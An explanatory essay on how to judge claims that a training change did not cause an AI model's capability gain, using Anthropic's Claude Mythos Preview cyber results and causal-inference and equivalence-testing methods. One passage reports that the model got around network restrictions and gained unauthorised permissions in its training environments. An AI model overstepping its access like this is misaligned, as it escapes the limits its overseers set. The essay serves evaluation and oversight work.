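# What evidence shows that an intervention did not cause an AI model's capability gain

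## What a developer claims when it says a change had no effect

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a new model does far better on these tests than the one before it, developers often say that a particular change, such as new training data or new tools, did not cause the gain. Such a no-effect claim denies that an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to a model or its setup, caused a gain in some capability. A capability is what a model can do when its users prompt and equip it well, and a score on one test measures it only roughly.

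Whether the denial is true affects what the developer can do about the skill. If one batch of data taught a model to attack software, the developer can leave that batch out next time, but there is no such batch if the skill comes along with general competence.

Developers make a model in stages, and an intervention can come at any of them. Pretraining on a large body of text and code produces the base model. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Much of this later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished model usually runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts.

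### The claim about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, largely because of how well it could attack software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to do something forbidden) twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

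In Anthropic's explanation, Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They call the capabilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and add that whatever makes a model better at patching flaws also makes it better at exploiting them.

At least one machine-learning researcher outside the company suspected instead that Anthropic had, for the first time, included cyberattacks directly in the model's reinforcement learning. This was speculation without inside information, but the circumstantial evidence is decent. Hacking is very well suited to reinforcement learning because attacks are hard to devise but easy to check, and there is plenty of software to practise on. Anthropic already had the coding environments, and it could have turned its own safety tests for hacking into training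 tasks with little extra work. The model's scores also rose enormously in cybersecurity, solidly in software engineering and less in most other areas. Larger pretraining runs tend to improve all skills somewhat, so a spike in one skill looks more like the result of training on that skill.

Evidence from later models is mixed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, having deliberately kept cyber tasks out of its training, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 still improved a great deal on those tasks. Quartz (2026) reported that it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, against 80% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. That supports Anthropic's account, at least for finding flaws. But Opus 5 turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 of the challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. One would expect such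 a gap if the Mythos models had been trained on something that Opus 5 had not, but also if they are simply larger. Prices are consistent with a difference in size, since Opus 5 sells for half the price of Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5 according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models.

Anthropic hedges about its newer models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, it writes that any cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training", and it used nearly the same wording for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. "Likely" is reasonable because a developer can learn from its records what went into a training run, but what produced a skill is a causal question.

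### An effect is a difference between two outcomes

In a hypothetical case simpler than Mythos, a developer fine-tunes a model on ordinary code. The model then solves 30% of a set of exploit tasks, while its predecessor solved 24%. The developer says the fine-tuning did not cause the gain.

Write Y(1) for the share of tasks the model solves with the fine-tuning, and Y(0) for the share it would have solved without the fine-tuning, all else being equal. The effect of the fine-tuning is

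*effect = Y(1) − Y(0)*

The developer did fine-tune the model, so Y(1) is 30%, ignoring measurement error. Y(0) is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. Testing the finished model cannot reveal it, because a single training run cannot both include the code and leave it out.

The predecessor's 24% can stand in for the missing Y(0) only if nothing else that affects the score changed between the two models. If Y(0) is 30%, the fine-tuning did nothing and the six-point gain came from other changes. If Y(0) is 20%, the fine-tuning added ten points and other changes took away four. If Y(0) is 33%, the fine-tuning lowered the score by three points and other changes raised it by nine. The developer's two scores, 24% and 30%, are consistent with all three cases.

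An AI developer can save a copy of the model just before the fine-tuning and train the copy without the code. This puts developers in a better position than doctors, who cannot treat a patient and also leave the same patient untreated. But the second run involves its own random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so it gives only an estimate of Y(0). It is also expensive at full scale.

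### Five things the denial can mean

Developers and their readers use sentences like "The fine-tuning did not cause the gain" to make at least five different claims, and evidence that would support one of them can be useless for another.

The strongest version of this claim is that the change's total effect, through all routes, was zero (Y(1) − Y(0) = 0). Hardly anyone could defend this literally, because training on anything alters the model's weights, and altered weights will change at least a few answers.

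A developer may instead mean that the fine-tuning had no effect by one particular route. Fine-tuning on ordinary code could raise exploit scores by making the model a better programmer in general, or because some of the files contained attack techniques. A causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, would show these as separate paths. Let Y(a, m) be the score when fine-tuning is done (a = 1) or not (a = 0) and general programming skill is m, and let M(a) be the skill that results from a. The total effect is then Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The part that bypasses programming skill is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), where the model is fine-tuned but its programming skill stays where it would have been without fine-tuning. This part can be zero even when the total effect is the full six points.

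Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview fits this reading best. Carlini and colleagues say that training produced the hacking skill through improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and deny only that explicit cyber training produced it. This offers little reassurance about the skill itself, since the next round of improvements in coding would probably increase it.

Often the developer means only that the effect was too small to matter, that is, that the size of Y(1) − Y(0) is below some margin. A true effect of six points is consistent with that claim if the margin is ten points, but not if it is two. Some points on a test also matter more than others. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control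 of the target program on 21 of them, and no other model did so on any of them with the same test software. On a test like this, going from no full takeovers to one would be a tiny change in percentage terms, but it might be the change a safety team most needs to know about.

A developer may also claim that the gain would have come anyway, in which case it needs to specify when and by what alternative route. The UK government's AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up "in a landscape where cyber performance was already rapidly improving", which might suggest that a similar model was on the way regardless. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that it was about seven months off, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If that is right, the gain would have come anyway by the following November, but not by April. Whatever changed with Mythos Preview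 brought the skill forward by about seven months, which is a real effect for people who have to patch software.

A claim of no effect can also mislead when one cause backs up another. Suppose the developer trained the hypothetical model on both ordinary code and a collection of security puzzles, and either alone would have been enough to raise its score to 30%. Removing only the code would leave the score at 30%, and so would removing only the puzzles. The developer could truthfully claim that neither made a difference given the other, even though the score would have been 24% without either.

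Finally, the sentence may mean that nobody intended the gain, which is not a causal claim. Two developers who carry out the same training run, with the same data and the same random choices, end up with identical weights even if one hopes for a model that can hack and the other for a helpful programmer. Y(1) and Y(0) are the same for both developers, and so is the difference between them.

The word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement allows this reading, which may matter for Mythos Preview. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes got around network restrictions in its training environments or obtained more permissions than it was supposed to have. When this helped to finish a task, the training may well have rewarded it. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had not set out to teach hacking, even if the training taught some. Whether it taught much is uncertain, because the tricks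 may have been simple ones that the model already knew.

The meaning of a claim easily changes when others retell it. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* says the skills were "not the result of targeted training". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. That is a claim about what the training contained, and it goes further than what Carlini and colleagues wrote. Anthropic did make a claim of that kind three months later, about Opus 5.

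### What else may have changed between 24% and 30%

In the invented case, suppose the developer makes the strong claim, that the change had no total effect, and a critic cites the six-point difference. Neither can support their position well without a list of everything else that differed between the two measurements. Such lists are long, and Anthropic's publications on its own models contain real examples of most of the items.

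The newer model may have a different base model, or may have gone through other rounds of fine-tuning that nobody mentioned because they seemed irrelevant. Different versions of a model can also share a name. Epoch AI found that part of a public disagreement about how good "Mythos Preview" was arose because people were comparing two versions of it, an early internal one and the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April.

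A newer model has usually also been trained on more recent text, which raises the risk of contamination, where test questions or their answers appear in the training data. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in the Linux operating system, the model referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues therefore relied mainly on zero-days, flaws that nobody had discovered before, because the model cannot have memorised those. Success on zero-days doesn't help settle the dispute over targeted training, because a model trained on thousands of old flaws would also get better at finding new ones.

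The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes a task in which the model must speed up a piece of low-level code. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup with the standard scaffold. Comparing Opus 4.6 on the experimental scaffold with Mythos Preview on the standard one would therefore make the older model look better.

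Elicitation is closely related to this. It means bringing out a capability that a model already has, and better prompts alone may do it. In one of ExploitBench's two variants, the test software sends extra messages urging the model to continue if it stops early. If the invented developer tested the new model with these messages and the predecessor without them, some of the six-point gain may reflect capability the predecessor already had.

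Budgets for time, text and money also belong on the list. Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens (small chunks of text) of working context even when they could handle a million, and re-ran its tests of Opus 4.6 to correct for it. Budgets also matter outside laboratory tests. Epoch AI counted 262% more serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations in May 2026 than in the 2025 baseline. That rise does not by itself prove that the model was better, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money behind them.

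Scoring rules also affect results. ExploitGym, another set of real flaws, can be scored under a strict rule, which counts an attempt as a success only if the model used the intended flaw, or a loose rule, which accepts any way in. Cheng and colleagues report 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6 under the strict rule, roughly a tenfold lead. Under the loose rule, the figures are 226 and 36, about a sixfold lead. Anthropic found that the grader for Cybench, an older test, had been marking correct solutions as wrong, so the newly published scores may not match the earlier ones. Mythos Preview also had only 10 tries at each Cybench challenge, while the other models had 30, so its score is more exposed to luck.

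Any of these differences could produce a six-point gain even if the fine-tuning had no effect. They could also hide an effect. For example, if the new model had a shorter time limit than its predecessor, the true gain is probably larger than six points. A tester can remove differences in the test setup, as ExploitBench did by running all models on identical software with the same limit of 300 turns. Any remaining gain reflects a real difference between the two models, but they differ in more than the fine-tuning.

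## What a partly known causal graph can rule out

A causal graph shows what each difference between two models could have affected and by what route, whereas a list of the differences does not show which ones mattered. Nobody can draw the complete graph for a large language model, but a partly known graph is sometimes enough to rule out a variable as a cause, and a well-developed theory covers when it is. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists developed that theory mostly for medicine, genetics and social science, so applying it to AI training takes a little imagination.

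### Paths, colliders and d-separation

Suppose the developer from the invented case trains several hundred small models. Some get a change to their pretraining data, some get the fine-tuning and some run in a new scaffold. For each model the developer records its capability (measured as directly as possible, with good tools and with refusals switched off), how often the finished model refuses to attempt a task, and its score on the exploit tasks. Suppose too that the true graph has these six arrows:

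- data change → capability
- fine-tuning → capability
- fine-tuning → refusals
- capability → score
- refusals → score
- scaffold → score

No arrow runs from the scaffold to capability, which already assumes good equipment. A better scaffold only raises the score.

A path is a sequence of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If they all point forwards, it is a directed path. The first variable is then an ancestor, or cause, of the last, and the last is its descendant. Fine-tuning is an ancestor of the score along two directed paths, one through capability and one through refusals. These graphs contain no loops, so no variable can be its own ancestor.

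A collider is a variable that two arrows on a path both point to, as capability is in data change → capability ← fine-tuning. If the developer decided on the data change and the fine-tuning separately, knowing that a model got one doesn't help predict whether it got the other. But among highly capable models, one that didn't get the data change probably got the fine-tuning, since something must have made it capable. Comparing only models with the same value of a collider therefore creates an association between its causes. Doing this with a non-collider removes an association instead. For example, fine-tuning raises both capability and refusals, so capable models tend to refuse more, but this pattern disappears among models that all had the fine-tuning.

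The general rule is called d-separation. A set of variables Z blocks a path between two other variables if the path contains a non-collider in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z. If Z blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them. In the example, capability and refusals together d-separate fine-tuning from the score. The scaffold and capability are d-separated even when Z is empty, because every path between them contains a collider at the score.

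Two assumptions connect the graph to data. The causal Markov condition says that if Z d-separates two variables, they are statistically independent among cases with the same values of Z. Conversely, faithfulness assumes that independence reflects a missing causal connection rather than effects that cancel. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, define a distribution as faithful to a graph if it contains no independences beyond those the Markov condition entails. Evidence that something is not a cause depends especially heavily on faithfulness, because it is usually a finding that two variables are independent.

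### Sorting causes when several graphs fit the data

Suppose an outside auditor has the developer's records but not the graph. The auditor can test which variables are independent, but different graphs can imply the same independences. Zhang (2008), in *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, gives X → Y → Z and X ← Y → Z as an example. In both graphs, X and Z are associated overall but independent among cases with the same Y. But changing X would change Y and Z only in the first graph.

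Two graphs are equivalent in this way if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, meaning colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) summarises all the equivalent graphs. It joins two variables with an arrow if the direction is the same in every graph, and with a plain line if the direction differs between graphs.

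The CPDAG for the developer's models keeps five of the six arrows. Capability and the score are both colliders in v-structures, which fixes the direction of every arrow into them. The link between fine-tuning and refusals becomes undirected, because reversing it creates no new v-structure or cycle. From the data alone, the auditor can't rule out that the developer chose to fine-tune the models that already refused most.

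Fang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence*, sort variables by looking across all the equivalent graphs. X is a definite cause of Y if it has a directed path to Y in every one of them, and a definite non-cause if it has such a path in none. If it has one in some graphs but not in others, X is a possible cause. Nobody has to list the graphs to do the sorting. It takes only X's neighbours in the CPDAG and a few independence tests:

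1. Find the parents of X (variables with an arrow into X) and its siblings (variables joined to X by a plain line).
2. Compare cases with the same values of the parents. If X and Y are independent among them, X is a definite non-cause of Y.
3. Otherwise, compare cases with the same values of the parents and the siblings. If X and Y are still associated, X is a definite cause.
4. Otherwise, look at groups of siblings that all have links to each other, making each group as large as possible. Compare cases with the same values of the parents and of one such group. If X and Y become independent for any group, X is a possible cause. If they stay associated for every group, X is a definite cause.

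The sorting stops at step 2 for the scaffold, which is a definite non-cause of capability because it has no parents in the CPDAG and is independent of capability. Refusals also have no parents, but they are associated with capability, so step 2 does not rule them out. Their only sibling is fine-tuning, and the association disappears among models with the same fine-tuning. Refusals are therefore a possible cause of capability, since they could have led to fine-tuning, which then led to capability. Fine-tuning is a definite cause because it stays associated with capability when the auditor compares models that refuse equally often.

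Step 4 can identify a definite cause even when no single route is certain. Fang and colleagues give an example from a network of lung diseases, in which lung cancer and bronchitis both cause shortness of breath. Smoking is linked to both diseases, but the data don't settle the direction of either link. The two arrows cannot both point into smoking, because that would create a v-structure that the data rule out. At least one therefore points out of smoking, so smoking causes shortness of breath in every graph that fits the data.

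Ruling a cause out is harder than ruling one in. X is a definite non-cause of Y only if the CPDAG has no path from X to Y that can be followed without going against an arrow, where undirected edges can be followed either way. Fine-tuning might raise capability by improving the model's programming, by showing it attack techniques, by making it more persistent or by teaching it to use a debugger. One active directed path is enough to make fine-tuning a cause, so a developer who shows that programming, attack techniques and persistence played no part has still not ruled out fine-tuning, because the debugger remains. Leaving the debugger off the graph doesn't help, because its route then becomes part of a direct arrow from fine-tuning to capability.

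### Allowing for hidden common causes

Fang and colleagues assume that the records include every common cause, which is hard to believe for AI training. For example, the developer may have fine-tuned only the models with bigger pretraining budgets, and the auditor may not have records of those budgets. The budget would then be a confounder, a common cause that can make fine-tuning look effective when it isn't or hide a real effect.

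Zhang works with partial ancestral graphs, which allow for such hidden causes. Each end of a link in these graphs carries one of three marks:

- A tail means that the variable at that end is a cause of the other, perhaps through intermediate steps.
- An arrowhead means that the variable at that end is not a cause of the other.
- A circle means that the equivalent graphs disagree.

A → B means that A causes B, though they may also have a hidden common cause. A ↔ B means that neither causes the other and that they have a hidden common cause. A o→ B means that B does not cause A, but A may or may not cause B.

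In the auditor's case, the first link becomes fine-tuning o→ capability. The arrowhead means that capability did not cause the fine-tuning, and the circle means that the association might come entirely from something hidden, such as the budget. The link between fine-tuning and refusals has circles at both ends, so its direction is unknown and it too might come from something hidden. Capability → score and refusals → score keep their tails, which mark capability and refusals as causes of the score. The table shows how the sorting changes, and what happens when the auditor also learns the order of events.

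| Does it cause it? | No hidden common causes | Hidden common causes allowed | Hidden causes allowed, time order known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold → capability | Definite non-cause | Definite non-cause | Definite non-cause |
| Capability → fine-tuning | Definite non-cause | Definite non-cause | Definite non-cause |
| Refusals → capability | Possible cause | Possible cause | Definite non-cause |
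| Fine-tuning → capability | Definite cause | Possible cause | Possible cause |
| Fine-tuning → score | Definite cause | Definite cause | Definite cause |

The last two rows are compatible because the auditor can be sure that fine-tuning affects the score without knowing whether it does so by making models more skilled or by making them refuse. Capability and refusals are independent among models with the same fine-tuning, which could not happen if the edges linking them to fine-tuning both had arrowheads at fine-tuning. Fine-tuning must therefore cause at least one of them, and both affect the score.

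If the developer had tossed a coin to decide which models to fine-tune, neither budget nor anything else could have influenced the choice. The circle at fine-tuning would become a tail, and fine-tuning would again be a definite cause of capability. The records alone do not show how the developer chose the models.

These methods assume data from hundreds of models. A frontier developer has only a handful of full-scale runs, far too few to test for statistical independence. The developer therefore has to infer much of the graph from knowledge of how the training works, or from small models, which may not behave like large ones.

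### Why data reveal non-causes more easily than causes

Ruling out a cause is demanding, even though arrowheads, which mean "not a cause", are the easiest marks to infer from data. They can be inferred from the associations that colliders create. The data change and the fine-tuning are independent across all models but associated among models of equal capability. This pattern can arise only if capability is a collider or a descendant of one, so capability cannot be a cause of either.

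A disappearing association is less informative. Capability and refusals become independent among models with the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning causes capability, refusals, or both, but the data do not settle which. In *A structure independent algorithm for causal discovery* (2011), Claassen and Heskes proved that two rules built on these patterns find every arrowhead that data can reveal, even with hidden common causes. Earlier methods needed seven rules. Tails are harder to find because they start from an either/or, and we have to rule out one option before we can conclude anything definite.

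*Definite Non-Ancestral Relations and Structure Learning* (Chen, Drton and Shojaie, 2021) gives a procedure that looks for definite non-causes directly, without first working out which variables are linked. It searches for pairs of independent variables, starting with tests that take few or no other variables into account. If two variables are independent with no others taken into account, neither causes the other. The procedure then checks whether taking one more variable into account makes an independent pair dependent. If it does, the added variable is not a cause of either member of the pair, or of any variable already taken into account.

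In tests on 200 random graphs of ten variables, adding the non-causes to two standard search methods helped both find the right class of graphs more often. With 10,000 simulated observations per graph, the improvement was clear for moderately sparse graphs but small for very sparse ones, where false discoveries could make the results worse. The procedure misses some definite non-causes, and it does not allow for hidden common causes.

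Most arrowheads in the auditor's graph point at capability and the score, ruling these out as causes of things that came earlier. They can show that a model's hacking skill did not cause its fine-tuning, but that was not in question. To rule out fine-tuning as a cause of capability, the auditor needs an arrowhead pointing at fine-tuning. If the developer assigned fine-tuning by coin toss, nothing in the graph causes it, so it cannot be a collider and no created association can rule it out as a cause. The auditor could then rule it out only by finding a plain independence between fine-tuning and capability.

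### What background knowledge adds

An auditor usually knows some things that are not in the data. Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, showed how to add this knowledge to a graph as required and forbidden arrows. Each addition may settle the direction of other arrows, because the opposite direction would create a loop or a v-structure that the data rule out. Meek gave four rules for finding these directions and proved that they find every direction that follows from the data and the added knowledge. A line stays undirected only if the graphs that fit both the data and the knowledge differ on its direction.

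*On the Representation of Pairwise Causal Background Knowledge and Its Applications* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three graphs fit the data on smoking, bronchitis and shortness of breath. Knowing only that smoking can cause shortness of breath rules out two of them. Knowledge that X does not cause Y can always be represented exactly in one graph, but knowledge that X causes Y sometimes can't. It may imply that X directly affects either A or B, and no pattern of arrows and plain lines expresses that choice.

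*Towards Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge* (Venkateswaran and Perković, 2024) extends Meek's approach to cases with hidden common causes. In its opening example, 35 graphs over four variables fit the data. Learning that C does not cause B cuts the number to 13, and all 13 share two further arrows that the data alone did not determine.

The most common background knowledge is the order of events, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. Researchers put variables into tiers by date and forbid every arrow from a later tier to an earlier one. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) gives an example in which this settles the direction of six links out of seven, compared with two without dates. If the developer fine-tuned each model before anyone measured its refusals, refusals cannot have led to the fine-tuning.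 The only possible causal path from refusals to capability went through fine-tuning, so the auditor can change refusals in the table from possible cause to definite non-cause.

Fine-tuning that came before the gain remains a possible cause. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) states that tiers, which group variables by when they occurred, settle which way a link points but never remove one. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) records partial knowledge in a grid, with 1 for "is a cause", −1 for "is not a cause" and 0 for "unknown". If the fine-tuning happened in March and the gain appeared in April, the dates put a −1 in the box for the gain causing the fine-tuning, but the box for the fine-tuning causing the gain still contains a 0. Dates can rule out only what came after the gain, such as a scaffold that the developer introduced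 in May.

### Predicting that an intervention will change nothing

A rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-calculus uses a causal graph, or part of one, to show when an intervention would make no difference. The calculus distinguishes P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happens to equal x, from P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets X to x in every case. Setting X overrides whatever normally determines it, so the graph for P(y | do(x)) has no arrows into X.

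In its simplest form, rule 3 of the calculus is

*P(y | do(x)) = P(y), if X and Y are d-separated once the arrows into X are removed.*

Models that refuse a lot tend to be more capable because fine-tuning raises both, so P(capability | refusals) differs from P(capability). If the developer switches refusals off, that intervention removes the arrow from fine-tuning to refusals. The only remaining path is refusals → score ← capability, which is blocked because score is a collider. By rule 3, P(capability | do(refusals)) = P(capability), so switching refusals off changes what the model is willing to do but not how capable it is.

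The rule gives no such guarantee for fine-tuning. No arrows point to fine-tuning, so the rule deletes nothing, and the arrow from fine-tuning to capability remains.

Zhang extended the rule to partial ancestral graphs. The auditor can be sure that setting X does not change Y if the graph contains no possibly directed path from X to Y, meaning a path with no arrowhead pointing back towards X. In Zhang's example, the data cover income, parents' smoking, smoking, genotype and lung cancer, but not profession, which affects both income and smoking. The partly known graph is enough to derive P(genotype | do(smoking)) = P(genotype) without any knowledge of biology. This means that making people smoke does not change their genes.

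If a causal graph has no directed path from an intervention to a capability, the intervention has no effect on that capability. But as Fang and colleagues point out, the effect can also be zero when a directed path exists.

### When two effects cancel

Suppose the fine-tuning makes the model able to solve 30% of the exploit tasks, up from 24%. It also makes the model refuse tasks that it could have solved, and these make up 6% of the test. The score is 24% before and 24% after. Adding up the two routes gives

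*effect on the score = (+6 points of skill) + (−6 points from refusals) = 0.*

An auditor who compares only fine-tuning and scores will find them independent and, assuming faithfulness, will list fine-tuning as a definite non-cause of the score. Fine-tuning had no total effect on the score, but it raised the capability by six points. Refusals offset that gain in the score, and anyone who bypasses the refusals will have access to it.

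Measuring capability as well may not expose the mistake. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx et al., 2020) discusses an old example about birth control pills. The pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancel, pills and thrombosis are independent overall but associated among women with the same pregnancy status. The same pattern would appear if pills and thrombosis were separate causes of pregnancy. Similarly, the auditor's data on fine-tuning, capability and score would fit a graph in which the score is a cause of capability.

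Dates are enough to reject that graph, because the test comes after the training, so the score cannot have caused the capability. With that arrow forbidden, Meek's procedure finds no graph that fits, so the auditor learns that an assumption has failed. Uhler and colleagues show that if the full order of the variables is known and no common causes are missing, one can test each arrow separately without relying on faithfulness. The auditor would then compare fine-tuned models with other models of equal capability and find that the fine-tuned ones score six points lower. Dates can therefore keep the auditor from wrongly concluding that the fine-tuning had no effect, though they cannot prove that it had none. This works only if somebody measured capability separately from the score.

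The usual defence of faithfulness is that effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly. In a system with three variables, the association between the first and the third is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃, where each *a* is the strength of one arrow. If the strengths are random, the chance that this sum is exactly zero is zero. Uhler and colleagues accept this argument but show that near-cancellation is also a problem, because in a finite sample a sum close to zero looks the same as zero. Larger graphs have many such sums, and at least one of them is often close to zero. They found near-cancellations surprisingly common even in graphs with ten variables and an average of two links each. If refusals lowered the score of the developer's model by 5.5 points instead of 6, the net gain would be half a point, which a test with a few hundred tasks could easily miss.

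People who design a system don't pick the strengths of its causal effects at random. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) argues that cancelling paths are very likely in engineered and evolved systems, because these often contain parts that keep something steady. Its example is a gene that compensates when another gene stops working. Similarly, a developer that teaches a model more about software and also trains it to refuse to help with attacks wants the refusals to offset the skill, though it would still take some luck for the two to match exactly.

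An experiment does not automatically solve this problem, because a model trained with the fine-tuning and one trained without it will both score 24%. Mazaheri and colleagues propose a second intervention that holds the compensating variable constant. Here, the developer would switch off refusals in both models and test them again. The model without the fine-tuning would score 24%, and the model with it would score 30%. In their simulations of ten-variable systems with cancelling paths, standard methods got about 15 to 19 links wrong per graph, while repeated interventions recovered most of the structure. The interventions had to be strong enough to produce visible changes, and the method assumes no hidden common causes.

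Hidden causes can also produce a cancellation. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden variable that affects the intervention with strength a and the outcome with strength b, while the intervention affects the outcome with strength c. The intervention and outcome are uncorrelated whenever ab + c = 0. Suppose the developer gives weaker base models more fine-tuning (a = 0.6), weakness lowers the score (b = −0.5), and fine-tuning raises it (c = 0.3). Then ab + c = −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, so the records show no correlation between fine-tuning and scores, even though the fine-tuning works. Choosing at random which models to fine-tune would remove the link between weakness and fine-tuning and reveal the effect. It would not help with the refusals, because the fine-tuning itself produces them.

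## Showing that an effect is too small to matter

With enough data, a developer can show that an effect is too small to matter, but can hardly ever show that it is exactly zero. In the invented case, the new model scored 30% and its predecessor scored 24%. We assume for now that the two models differ only in the fine-tuning, so the effect is the difference between their true success rates.

### Why a non-significant difference proves little

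Suppose each model attempted 200 tasks from a large pool, a separate 200 for each. The predecessor solved 48 and the new model 60. Other tasks from the pool would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error measures how much the six-point gain would typically vary for that reason:

*standard error = √(0.24 × 0.76/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.044, or 4.4 points.*

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gain, here from about −3 to +15 points. It includes zero, so the gain is not statistically significant. If the developer truthfully reported that, many readers would conclude that the fine-tuning did nothing. But the interval also includes a gain of 15 points, which would be more than half the predecessor's score.

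*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data were too few or too variable to detect one. Scientists often confuse the two. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 journal articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect.

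The developer's data slightly support the critic. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the data are under two exact hypotheses. An observed gain of six points is about 1.7 times as probable if the true effect is ten points as it is if the true effect is zero. That is very weak evidence, since one rule of thumb requires a ratio of 8.

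### Testing against a margin

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts by assuming that the effect is large, and the developer needs enough data to reject that assumption. The standard version, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, set out for psychologists, consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the results, choose an equivalence margin, the largest effect that counts as too small to matter. Here it is 5 points.
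2. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is +5 points or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true effect is −5 points or less.
4. If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, conclude that the effect is within the margin.

This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between −5 and +5 points. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. The developer's interval runs from about −1 to +13, so the claim fails this test. It could hardly have passed with 200 tasks per model, because at these success rates the interval is about 14 points wide and the allowed range is only 10.

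With enough data, an effect can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved puzzles in English and in Korean. Four showed a detectable difference between the languages, but it was at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

A safety team usually worries only about gains, so the developer can drop step 3 and show only that the upper end of the 90% interval is below +5. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a re-examination of an experiment on electrical brain stimulation, used a one-sided test because only effects in one direction would have supported the original finding. A one-sided test needs less data, but a model whose score fell by 20 points would also pass it. A fall that large needs an explanation, since refusals may be hiding a gain in skill.

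The verdict depends heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs and found five equivalent under a strict margin and all ten under a slightly looser one. A developer who sets the margin after seeing the data can therefore sometimes determine the result. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a model compressed to run more cheaply was as good as the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin set in advance.

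Some researchers do justify their margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because its better and worse groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. The brain-stimulation study used the smallest effect that the original experiment had a one-in-three chance of detecting. That is sensible for judging an old experiment but not a dangerous capability, because a less sensitive earlier test would give a wider margin. It makes more sense to base the margin on the smallest gain that would change what the developer does, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. That gain may be a single success if the previous model solved nothing.

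### How many tasks the test needs

The number of independent tasks per model is roughly

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²*

where p is the success rate, m is the margin, and z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. An error rate of 5% makes z₁ equal to 1.645. The value of z₂ depends on power, which is the chance that the claim passes if the true effect is zero. For a one-sided test with 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. An equivalence test can fail at either end, so each end gets only half of the 20% chance of failure, and z₂ rises to 1.282. With a 25% success rate and a 5-point margin,

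*one-sided: (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.375/0.0025 ≈ 930 tasks*

*equivalence: (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.375/0.0025 ≈ 1,285 tasks.*

If the fine-tuning really adds two points, the effect is only three points below the margin, and the one-sided test needs about 2,600 tasks.

AI developers were slow to adopt this kind of planning. Most published scores had no error bars when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the basic formulas. Miller calculated that detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,000 questions under reasonable assumptions. Tests of dangerous skills are often far smaller. ExploitBench, for example, uses only 41 security flaws.

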